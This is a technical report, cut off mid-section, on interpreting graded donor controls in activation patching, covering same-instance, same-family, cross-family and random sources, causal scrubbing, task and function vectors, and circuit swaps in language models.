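# Interpreting graded donor controls: same-instance, same-family, cross-family and random sources

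## What donor controls are and what the four grades compare

A donor control is an experiment that tests whether some part of a trained neural network's computation depends on the particular input the network is processing. The network is usually a language model. The experimenter replaces something the model computed from that input with its counterpart from a run on another input, called the donor, and records any effect on the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs.

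Suppose a model must solve this problem immediately, without written working: a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, what is a? The answer is 6. In a partner problem, the 3 is changed to a 4, so the answer is 7. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, ran Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, on a thousand such pairs. While the model processed one problem, Shalev Merin replaced its internal state at the changed digit with the state from the partner problem, after every layer. The model then gave the partner's answer in 99.8% of pairs, although the text of its own problem had not changed. The same replacement at five later tokens, between the equation for b and the answer position, produced the partner's answer in only about 8% of pairs.

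The 99.8% result is nearly guaranteed, because replacing everything the model stores at a digit is nearly the same as retyping the digit. Shalev Merin used that swap to check that the procedure works. The 8% result is more informative because it shows that whatever is stored at the five later tokens seldom decides the answer by itself.

### Hidden states, caches and activation patching

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state at that layer and position. The arithmetic swap transferred a hidden state.

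Tokens exchange information through attention, for which each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, from every token's state. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they draw. The model stores the keys and values of the text it has already processed in the key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) let the model generate a chosen number of tokens, overwrite the prompt's part of the cache from a chosen layer upwards, and then let generation continue.

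The general technique is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's activations (its internal values) during one run with activations saved from a previous run on a different input. In their example, the experimenter saves a state from a run on "The Louvre is in", writes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output shifts from Rome towards Paris.

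A patch of this kind detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so swapping states between them cannot show which parts of the model handle English, or landmarks in general. If the other prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the patch would test for language but not for the landmark. The choice of donor therefore determines which difference is tested, and graded controls use several donors to test several differences.

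### The four grades

The recipient is the input the model is running on when the material is inserted, and the donor is the input the material came from. The material can be a hidden state, a stretch of cache, a sequence of latent tokens (vectors that some models generate in place of written reasoning) or a circuit (a subset of the model's components that carries out a task). The baseline for every comparison is the matched source, which is either the recipient's own material or material from the same instance.

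| Grade | Donor | Example, for the recipient a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-instance | the recipient itself, a repeat run or a rewording | the same problem in other words |
| Same-family | another instance of the same kind of task | a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 2 |
| Cross-family | an instance of a different kind of task | a question about a capital city |
| Random | an arbitrary real input, or artificial noise | any prompt in the dataset, or a random vector |

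A family is whatever the experimenter has grouped together. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues built nine families of Python programming tasks, such as sorting, searching and shortest paths, with ten problems in each, and posed every problem in two versions that require different algorithms. Their graded donors are, in order, another problem in the family that requires the same algorithm as the recipient, the recipient's own problem posed for a different algorithm, and a problem from another family. Both donors from within the family count as same-family here, even the one that shares the recipient's problem, because it requires a different program. If the tasks were grouped by algorithm instead, these two donors would belong to different families.

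The grades are slightly different for circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examined tasks that combine simpler ones. It kept only the circuits for the right simple tasks, the circuits for the wrong simple tasks, or random sets of components of equal size. The right circuits preserved the most predictions, but the wrong ones still did far better than the random sets. The paper attributes the gap between right and wrong circuits to the correct source, and suggests that a common format or common task cues contribute to the gap between wrong circuits and random sets.

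"Same instance" covers three procedures. One is the self-swap, which replaces the recipient's state with an identical copy of itself and should leave the output unchanged. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) calls it the sham control. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), replacing a model's keys with its own reproduced the unmodified score of 0.665 bit for bit. If a self-swap does change the output, the code has a bug and none of the donor scores can be trusted.

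A repeat run is a weaker control because the same prompt may not give the same output twice, so it measures background variation. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* that self-swaps reproduced the model's continuation token for token on every item they checked. They still made each comparison within a single run, because long answers could differ between runs even when the model always chose its most likely next token.

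Rewording a prompt can change the model's hidden states a great deal, even when the instance stays the same. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) keep a maths question fixed and change the instruction around it. One prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the other asks for only the answer. They then insert hidden states from the first run into the second.

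"Random" is more confusing, because it can describe two kinds of control that can give opposite results. In some papers, it means a real input chosen at random. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares carefully chosen donor pairs with uniformly random pairs from within one task, so its random donor would count here as a same-family one. In other papers, it means noise. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses random perturbations with the same norm, or overall size, as the real change.

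*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) compared the two kinds of random source. It corrupted the keys in a model's cache with either genuine keys from other passages or noise, aiming in both cases for a cosine similarity of 0.822 to the true keys (1 would mean the same direction). At the first step of a graded sweep, noise cut accuracy from 0.665 to 0.030. The genuine keys did no harm in the early steps and lowered accuracy gradually. The match in similarity is nominal, because the noise's similarity was set by a formula and not measured afterwards, but the gap in accuracy is so large that it is hard to treat the two as one control. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already recommended replacing tokens with other real tokens, partly because some other corruptions seemed to push models into abnormal behaviour. From here on, this report specifies the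 kind of random source each time.

### Pairing donors with recipients

The obvious way to assign donors is to shuffle the list of inputs and let each one receive from whatever lands in its place. The trouble is that some inputs land in their own place. For a list of n inputs, each has a 1/n chance of this, so a shuffle produces one self-donation on average, however long the list. The chance of avoiding it altogether is

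1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + …

which approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as *k-Anonymity by Partitions Maximizes Perfect Matchings* (2026) works through in an appendix. Roughly 63% of ordinary shuffles leave at least one input as its own donor.

A single accidental self-swap hardly matters among a thousand inputs, but in a family of ten it makes up a tenth of the pairs and, on average, shrinks the measured gap between the matched source and the same-family donors by a tenth. The error is largest when the donor pool is smallest, which is usually in the same-family grade.

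A derangement is a reassignment in which no input is its own donor. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, arranges the examples in one closed ring, so that each activation goes to exactly one other example. This changes only the pairing of activations with examples, not the overall collection of activations. Yang points out that the recipient still ends up in a hybrid state, part its own and part foreign, that no single input might produce. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) draws its derangement within groups of prompts of similar length, one of several kinds of matching that are relevant to the more distant donors.

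The same kind of control can be used in training. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) studied a model that completes computer-aided design programs after reading a header about the intended design. Its control model trained on the same programs and headers, but with every header attached to the wrong program. The control model had therefore already seen wrong headers before the test, and it had no correct pairings to learn from.

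### Three designs, three meanings of a better score

Researchers use donors in three kinds of experiment, and "the matched source beats the donor" has a different sense in each.

In the simplest design, the experimenter replaces a state the model already had and measures the harm. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues do this when they overwrite the prompt cache and count how many problems the model still solves. The matched source is then the state the model would have used anyway, and it does better than the donor if the replacement lowers the score. Accuracy could drop because the donor lacked something the recipient needed or because it brought in something disruptive, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

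The reverse procedure inserts a state where it is missing and measures how much performance improves. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave the small model Gemma 2-2B patterns of three tokens in which the last repeats the first. With one example, the model completed 17% of new patterns correctly. Wessel then inserted the outputs of selected attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) from a run with ten examples, and accuracy rose to 88%. Because the recipient's own state is deficient here, the matched donor has to come from a run on the same material with more examples, and it is better than another donor if it restores more accuracy.

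The baseline rate of help may be above zero, because even inserting a random vector can lead to a correct answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues took the insertions that had led to a correct answer and replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same norm. Of these, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

The harm from replacing a component can differ from the benefit of restoring it in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising, and use a toy circuit to explain the difference. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, replacing one does no harm because the other still works, while restoring one in a corrupted run repairs the output. If the output needs both components, replacing either does harm, and restoring only one doesn't help. A donor that does no damage may therefore have replaced a component that the model uses but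 that has a backup.

The third kind of experiment tests whether the answer moves towards the donor's answer. Examples are Shalev Merin's arithmetic swap and the twin test in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), which changes one number in a question to get a donor with a different answer. A high score for the donor is evidence that the output depends on the swapped state, whereas in the harm design a donor that does well is evidence against this. The donor's answer must also differ from the recipient's, which a derangement alone does not guarantee.

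Harm and movement can diverge, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) shows for a model that reasons in latent tokens. Swapping the state at the start of the latent sequence changed the prediction in 98.7% of cases and turned it into the donor's answer in 90.1%. Two steps later, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%, so in nearly a fifth of cases the swap changed the prediction without producing the donor's answer.

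In this design, the matched source "beats" the donor in one of two senses. The recipient may keep its own answer despite the swap, which is evidence against the answer depending on the swapped location. Or a donor from the same instance may change the output more than an outside donor does. *RouteVerify* (2026), which studies models that check the steps of a solution, makes the second comparison, using one donor from the same problem and one from another. It uses "matched" differently, for the outside donor, because that donor resembles the recipient in the type and place of its error. The paper reports the difference between the two effects and warns against interpreting their ratio as the share of an underlying mechanism.

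Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three designs in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to study where a model stores its estimate of how sure it is. In Gemma 3 27B, they looked at the state on the line break just after the model's answer. When they corrupted the answer, stated confidence collapsed, and restoring that single state brought part of it back. Replacing the state with an average partly disrupted the confidence reports. Moving it from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered stated confidence more than swaps between trials of equal confidence did. That last comparison is the best evidence of what the state contains, because donors of equal confidence come from questions and answers that are just as different from the recipient's.

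### Two puzzling patterns

If the matched source beats every donor, including the nearest member of its family, the result is fairly easy to interpret, but two mixed outcomes are harder.

One possible result is that the matched source beats cross-family donors but not same-family ones. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) shows the same-family half of this result in a chemistry model that generates latent tokens for a molecule before it answers. When given another molecule's tokens instead, the model kept 94.5–103.3% of its matched score on six molecule-improvement tasks. On describing molecules, the swap lowered a text-overlap score by 0.0024, which was within the margin of error, while removing the tokens lowered it by 0.0949. The study had no cross-family donor, but Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested one and found that, in the lower layers, a cache from another family did clearly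 more damage than either kind of same-family cache.

In the other case, the matched source beats random sources but none of the closer ones. The upper layers gave a similar result in the same cache experiments. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 90% with its cache unchanged, 88% when the upper-layer cache came from a prompt with the usual chat formatting but meaningless filler for content, and 48% when zeros filled the same slots. The upper-layer cache had to be well-formed, but it hardly mattered whether it came from the actual question.

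There are four competing interpretations of these patterns. The first is that the grades measure resolution, so the nearest donor that does worse than the matched source shows how fine a distinction between inputs the swapped part carries. The second is that when same-family donors do as well as the matched source, the model runs one computation for the whole family. For example, Wessel found that certain heads in Llama 3.1-8B helped equally whether or not donor and recipient shared any tokens. The third, a deflationary interpretation, is that the same tie shows the swapped part does nothing specific to the input and perhaps serves only as a prompt or a placeholder. The fourth and most sceptical is that donor scores alone cannot identify a specialised computation, whatever the scores are. Much of the evidence for this comes from Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not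 Transferable*.

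## The view that score differences show how finely a computation depends on its input

The case for treating donor grades as a measurement is easiest to see in a network that adds three numbers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network, with inputs x, y and z. It might add x and y first, store the subtotal at some internal location, and then add z. To test this guess, an experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the state at that location with the state from a donor run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a test for movement towards the donor in which the hypothesis predicts the exact output for every pair of inputs.

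The hypothesis also predicts which swaps will change nothing. The input (0, 3, 8) differs from (1, 2, 3) in all three numbers, but its first two still add up to 3, so swapping in its state should leave the output at 6. The prediction holds even if the location contains traces of z. As Geiger and colleagues note, a state can correlate with z without the network using it there as information about z.

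A donor control is a less precise version of this test. The experimenter usually has no exact hypothesis about what a component stores, but can still find out which donors are interchangeable with the recipient.

### How a donor grade tests a partition

Let h(x) be the state that some component computes from an input x. Inserting the state of a donor d into a run on the recipient r gives an outcome F(r, h(d)). Now suppose the inserted state affects the outcome only through one feature of the donor, f(d), such as the subtotal above. Then F(r, h(d)) = G(r, f(d)) for some function G, and whenever f(d) = f(r),

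F(r, h(d)) = G(r, f(d)) = G(r, f(r)) = F(r, h(r)).

The last term is the outcome with the recipient's own state, so any donor that shares the feature does exactly as well as the matched source.

A feature f partitions the inputs into groups, one for each of its values. Task families also partition the inputs, and a same-family donor is another member of the recipient's family. If f has the same value for every member of a family, same-family donors must score the same as the matched source. If they score lower, at least one family contains inputs with different values of f, so the component carries a distinction finer than the families.

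*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines this idea formally for images. Two images belong to the same causal class if showing either one to an observer, with nothing else changed, makes a given behaviour equally likely. In the paper's example, a horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar predicts the behaviour just as well, but only because a hidden factor produces both, and adding a vertical bar to the image has no effect. The paper proves that, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero, the causal classes are either the same as the classes based on prediction or coarser. Correlations therefore tend to suggest more distinctions than matter to the behaviour, and intervention is needed to find which ones do.

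### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, extends the test from one location to a whole hypothesis about a network. Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether either condition holds. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so A's activation should be exchangeable between them. D's activation should be exchangeable too, because D needs only one condition to hold, but B's should not, because 6 passes its check and 0 fails. The algorithm makes every kind of swap the hypothesis permits, all in the same run, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Redwood Research describes the method as testing "equivalence classes on inputs", which are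 the groups of a partition.

People who say a component doesn't matter for a task usually mean only that the model doesn't depend on which input the component's activation came from. The replacements therefore come from other real inputs, which breaks the link between the activation and the current input but leaves everything else about the component as usual.

In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the swaps permitted by two sets of claims about the mechanism preserved 88% and 84% of the performance when tested separately, and 72% when the researchers combined the claims. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. For induction, which means continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text, a simple account preserved only 35%. This rose to 86% when the researchers let the components depend on more of the input, for example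 on three consecutive tokens instead of one. The original partition was too coarse because it treated inputs as interchangeable when the model processed them differently.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* provides better evidence that such scores measure something. It used artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Swapping the first two digits, which leaves every subtotal the same, added no error. The error grew with the number of subtotals a hypothesis got wrong.

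Interpreting any particular score is harder. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote of being "pretty confused" about how to interpret its percentages. The test is also difficult to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained specifically to have small, readable circuits, but reports that even these circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The study used average activations as replacements instead. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check causal claims.

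### Splitting the gap into three steps

Many experiments report only the gap between the matched source and a random one. With all four grades, that gap splits into three parts:

matched − random = (matched − same-family) + (same-family − cross-family) + (cross-family − random)

The first difference, or instance step, is the drop in score from losing whatever distinguishes the recipient from the rest of its family. The family step is the further drop from losing what the family has in common but other families lack. The general step is the drop from losing what all the families share.

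In this invented example, a model answers short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, with equal numbers of each, and gets 90% right. If the recipient is 14 + 23, a same-family donor is another addition problem, a cross-family donor is a subtraction or multiplication problem, and the random source is a real passage of ordinary prose. The experimenter replaces the state of one component at a time and counts how many answers are still right.

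| Component | Matched | Same-family | Cross-family | Random (prose) | Instance step | Family step | General step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

A carries the operands, B carries the operation, and C carries only the general format of an arithmetic problem, yet all three components beat the random source by 0.88. An experimenter with no other control would see the same result for each and might call all three input-specific. A's family step isn't zero because the three families use numbers of different sizes, so an addition donor sometimes shares an operand with the recipient, but a donor from another family rarely does.

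This only works if the random source comes from outside the families. If the experimenter instead picked random problems from the pooled dataset, a third of them would be addition problems, and component B would score 0.90 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.40. Its gap over random would shrink from 0.88 to 0.50, and its general step would be −0.25, which could be mistaken for a finding but results only from the mixture. Component C would score 0.90 and appear to do nothing.

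A's same-family score also sets a lower bound on how many values the component must distinguish. Suppose A affects the answer through a feature that takes k values among addition problems. Two problems drawn at random share its value at least 1/k of the time, and the swap is then harmless. If the model is equally accurate for every value, the same-family score can't fall below 0.90/k. With a score of 0.35, k must be at least 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, so the feature has at least three values and can't be a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the sum requires carrying a digit.

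The calculation gives only a lower limit. The same 0.35 could come from three equally common values, if a donor with the wrong value left 7.5% of answers correct, or from hundreds of values, if the model could recover the operands from elsewhere about a third of the time. The size of a step depends on how often donors match the recipient by chance and how often the model still answers correctly when they don't, so a large step doesn't necessarily mean that the computation depends finely on its input.

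The difference between same-instance and same-family donors can vary by model. In experiments on three-token patterns, Wessel compared two donors for the heads that carry the rule. The matched donor contained the recipient's own example, and the other followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. Both worked about equally well in Llama 3.1-8B. But on patterns in which the third token repeats the first, the donor with different tokens produced only 69% of the matched donor's effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. Wessel interprets this to mean that the heads in Gemma and Qwen carry something about the particular tokens in addition to the abstract rule.

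### What each pattern supports

On the measurement view, each pattern supports a limited statement about the component.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The matched source beats all donors | The component carries some distinction between members of the same family, and the outcome reflects it. |
| It beats cross-family and random sources only | Some difference between the families matters. The outcome reflects no difference within a family. |
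| It beats random sources only | Something that the families share and the random source lacks matters. The outcome reflects no difference between instances or families. |
| It beats nothing | The outcome reflects none of the tested differences. The component may be unused, or the model may have a backup. |
| The scores are out of order, with a closer donor doing worse than a more distant one | The experimenter's idea of closeness doesn't match what the component carries, unless chance or the scoring explains the order. |

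The middle rows assume that the experimenter has shown the scores to be practically equal, which takes more than failing to find a difference.

A win in this table counts for more than a tie. If the matched source scores higher than a grade of donors, some distinction at that level matters, and one clear case is enough to establish this. A conclusion drawn from a tie concerns every distinction at that level, so it can hold only for the component, outcome and inputs in the experiment.

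The measured outcome is the easiest of these limits to overlook. Suppose an experimenter tests the location that holds x + y but records only whether the network's final answer is odd or even. A donor with a subtotal of 5 will then score as well as one with a subtotal of 3, even though the location holds the exact subtotal.

The choice of component matters because the same information may be elsewhere, or in only part of the state. Swapping the whole state could bring in a useful part and a harmful part at once, and tied scores would then hide both effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a more selective swap, which converts the state into new coordinates, exchanges some of them, and converts the result back.

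*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports a result that held for only some inputs. The experiments tested whether the language model BERT stored the relation between two words, such as "pugs" and "dogs", when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If it did, swapping internal states between examples with the same relation should leave BERT's answer unchanged, and swapping them between examples with opposite relations should reverse it. After about 7 million swaps at one location, covering every pair of examples, the researchers found four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which all the swaps behaved as predicted. Groups that large would almost never arise by chance. But the largest contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (those in the position of "pugs"), so the result held only within one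 area of meaning. The researchers also warned that larger groups might exist, because their search was not exhaustive and the model might store the relation in different places for different inputs.

A dataset may also contain too few suitable donors. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with one name at three particular positions and another name at three more. The web probably contains only one such text, so no other text with that feature could be the donor.

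Average scores can match even when swaps change individual outputs, and this can happen even with many donors. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a program that should add a list of numbers ending in either 1 or −1, but always returns a total that is 2 too high. Replacing the last number with one from another list leaves the output unchanged half of the time, removes the error a quarter of the time, and doubles it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, which hides the program's dependence on the last number, but comparing the outputs item by item reveals it. In a donor control, this means counting how many answers changed as well as how many were right.

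### Why the family label may not be what the component carries

When the matched source scores higher than cross-family donors but not same-family ones, the result shows only that the component carries something that differs between families, not that it represents the family. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation, as Redwood Research explains. Two features that always occur together in the dataset create the same groups of inputs, so no swap between those groups can separate them. If they occur together most of the time, the test is still unlikely to reveal that a hypothesis names the wrong feature.

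In the invented example, component B carries the operation by design. An experimenter with only the scores could not rule out that B instead carries the printed plus sign or the typical size of the numbers. Donors that separate these features, such as addition problems written in words, would help.

Wessel's patterns raise the same problem. When Gemma was given a prompt with two tokens and no examples, it tended to repeat the first token if the inserted activations came from prompts following the first-token rule, and the second if they came from prompts following the other rule. This is strong evidence that the activations determine which token the model copies. But with only two rules, "the third token matches the first" and "copy from the first position" describe the same prompts, so an abstract rule and a simple instruction about position would give identical donor scores.

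Even when the experimenter has identified the right feature, the scores don't show how the model computes it. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a program that compares 1/x with 1/y and a hypothesis that the program compares x with y. For positive numbers the two comparisons give equivalent answers, so the hypothesis passes perfectly.

### Features that don't fit on one scale

Inputs can be similar in one respect and different in another, as Darade and Thorat (2026) demonstrated in *Represented Is Not Computed* by changing one variable at a time. The four grades, however, suggest a single scale of distance, from the recipient itself to something unrelated.

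They trained small transformers to find a digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from zero at the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15, because 255 is 15 × 16 + 15. In general, the answer is the remainder when N / B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. Three separately trained models answered an average of 99.83% of new problems correctly.

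The formula suggests that a model might compute B^D, then the quotient N/B^D, and pass the result to the positions where it writes its answer. Darade and Thorat first looked for these quantities with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from the model's internal state. At the token for D, the probes recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. A formula fitted directly to N, B and D explained only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% in the quotient. It looked as if the model had computed both quantities and kept them at that token.

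Next they tested what the answer positions take from the token. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that those positions read from the token, but left the token's own state unchanged. Each recipient had three donors: one that differed from it only in N, one only in B and one only in D. All three had a different answer from the recipient. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, changing any of the three variables should have affected the output.

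| Donor differs from the recipient only in | Recipient's answer kept | Donor's answer produced |
|---|---|---|
| the number N | 100% | 0% |
| the base B | 100% | 0% |
| the digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

Donors that differed in N or B tied with the matched source, while donors that differed in D changed every answer. The recipients were the same in all three conditions, so a difference between sets of problems can't explain the result. The D donors make the ties much more informative by showing that the same swap can have an effect. They also show that the model uses this route, as does the drop in accuracy to 32% when the route was blocked completely.

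The quotient was therefore available at the token, but the answer positions didn't use it from there. Some of this information was there before training, since the probes could recover the quantities fairly well from the untrained networks. This fits the pattern that Chalupka and colleagues describe, in which correlations suggest more distinctions than have any effect. Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to this one route and don't rule out that the model computes the formula at the answer positions, where N, B and D arrive by mostly separate paths.

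The choice of layers also mattered. When the researchers replaced the keys and values in only the most sensitive layer, the model gave the D donor's answer 68% of the time and kept the recipient's 25% of the time. An experiment limited to that layer would have underestimated how completely the route depends on D.

These results help to explain scores that come out of order, but small samples or the scoring method can also reverse the order. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) inserted states from emotional texts into runs on other texts and counted a success when the model's prediction moved towards the donor's emotion. Donors with a different emotion from the recipient succeeded in all 17 pairs, and donors with the same emotion succeeded in 75–87.5% of 8 pairs. The difference is only one or two failures, and the confidence intervals overlap. The scoring may also favour the more distant donors, because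 a prediction that already matches the donor's emotion has less room to move towards it.

That explanation does not work for Darade and Thorat's swaps, where the gap is 100 percentage points. If an experimenter grouped these problems into families by number and base, a donor that differed only in D would be a same-family donor and would destroy every answer. A donor that differed only in N would be a cross-family donor and would do no harm, so cross-family donors would score higher than same-family ones. If the experimenter instead grouped the problems by digit position, same-family donors would do no harm in the same swaps and cross-family donors would destroy every answer.

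## The view that a tie with same-family donors shows a shared computation

Some researchers take a tie with same-family donors as evidence of a shared computation. If the internal state from one antonym problem works as well as the state from another, they reason, the model has presumably extracted what antonym problems have in common and left out the particular words. On the measurement view, the tie supports only the claim that the outcome reflects no difference within the family.

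This inference fails if the swapped state doesn't affect the model's output, because any donor would then do equally well. Experiments that insert a state where it is missing avoid this problem, because the model couldn't do the task with a useless donor. The best-known of these experiments come from research on in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

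### Task vectors and function vectors

After reading "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that this happens in two steps. The model condenses the examples S into a vector A(S) that represents the task, and then applies that vector to the query x:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T([S, x]) is the model's normal output. Under this hypothesis, the vector doesn't depend on the query, and the second step doesn't use the examples directly.

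To test it, they ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They call this saved state a task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector. The dummy-query run is a same-family donor because it contains the task but not the recipient's query.

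Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, they reached only 10–20%. The experiment had no donor with the recipient's own query, so the remaining gap may arise because the task vector lacks something specific to the query or because the model needs direct access to the examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes such a near-tie part of its definition, under which a task vector has formed only if inserting it brings performance close to the level with examples and above the level without them.

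Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, replaced the single donor with an average over many. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then scrambled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the correct answer, averaged over all tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

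Averaging helps explain why donors with different content work, because it mostly cancels out what is peculiar to each prompt and keeps what the prompts share. On six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that it answered correctly with ten examples. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The shared part is therefore enough for much of the performance, although the individual states may contain more.

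Later work has narrowed what "common" means. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors built from heads that encode a concept consistently across formats were more stable, but these are not the ones that drive performance on the task. Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked in 20 other prompt templates (40.0% accuracy without examples, against 6.2% for the unaided model), though those templates changed only the prefixes and separators. The two findings seem to conflict but may both hold, since vectors that point in different directions can still have the same effect. Testing whether the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors are interchangeable requires swapping them between the two kinds of prompt.

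It is also unclear how abstract a task vector is. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may be more like a blended example than a rule, even though it works for new queries.

### One donor as a control and as a test

In Wessel's experiments, the donor with the recipient's rule but different tokens serves two purposes. In the appendix, it is a negative control that the matched donor must beat before an effect is credited to the circuit. In the main text, it is used to test whether certain heads carry an abstract rule, and the best possible result is a tie with the matched donor.

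The table gives the accuracy on prompts with one example, when the third token repeats the first.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Matched donor | Same rule, different tokens | Randomly chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

Llama would fail the appendix's criterion because its matched donor did no better than the control, but the main text's reasoning makes it the clearest case of an abstract rule. The main text's interpretation is better. A donor with different tokens is a good test of whether the heads merely copy tokens, and the tie is evidence that they don't. This donor can't be a control for the rule, because it has the same rule as the recipient.

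Testing for the rule requires a donor that follows the other rule. As described earlier, Gemma's answer to a bare two-token prompt depended on which rule the donor followed. But an insertion might make the model repeat one of the two tokens regardless of the donor's rule. The share of first-token answers with one kind of donor and the share of second-token answers with the other could then total at most 100%. For Llama, using donors with different tokens, the shares were 38.5% and 38.0%, which total 76.5%, so those results alone don't exclude this explanation.

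Wessel's function vectors do rule it out, at least for Gemma. Each rule had one vector, averaged over many prompts, so neither vector could contain the recipient's tokens. The vector for the first rule produced the first token in 86% of cases, and the vector for the second rule produced the second token in 88.5%. Random vectors of the same norm produced almost no correct answers. The main weakness is that Wessel multiplied the vectors by 25. At its natural strength, the vector for the first rule achieved only 2%, so the experiment is better evidence of what the average contains than of how much the model normally relies on it.

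When Wessel also disabled the heads that retrieve the answer token, accuracy fell from 86% to 13% for one rule and from 88.5% to 28.5% for the other. The vector supplied the rule, but later heads still had to apply it to the particular tokens. Todd and colleagues similarly describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it.

A tie shows that two problems share an instruction at the point of the swap, but everything after that point could be specific to each problem. For example, a vector for naming capitals works equally well for France and Japan, yet the model must still find Paris for one and Tokyo for the other, and it may store those two facts in quite different places.

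### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

Swapping whole circuits tests more of the computation than swapping one vector. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) swaps whole circuits on a copying task. The model reads five arbitrary words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence come from a single band of word frequency in the model's training text. The researchers matched the four bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency.

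They used ACDC, an automated procedure that goes through the connections between a model's components and removes each one whose corruption barely changes the output. The connections that remain form the circuit. They ran it on three samples from each of the five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

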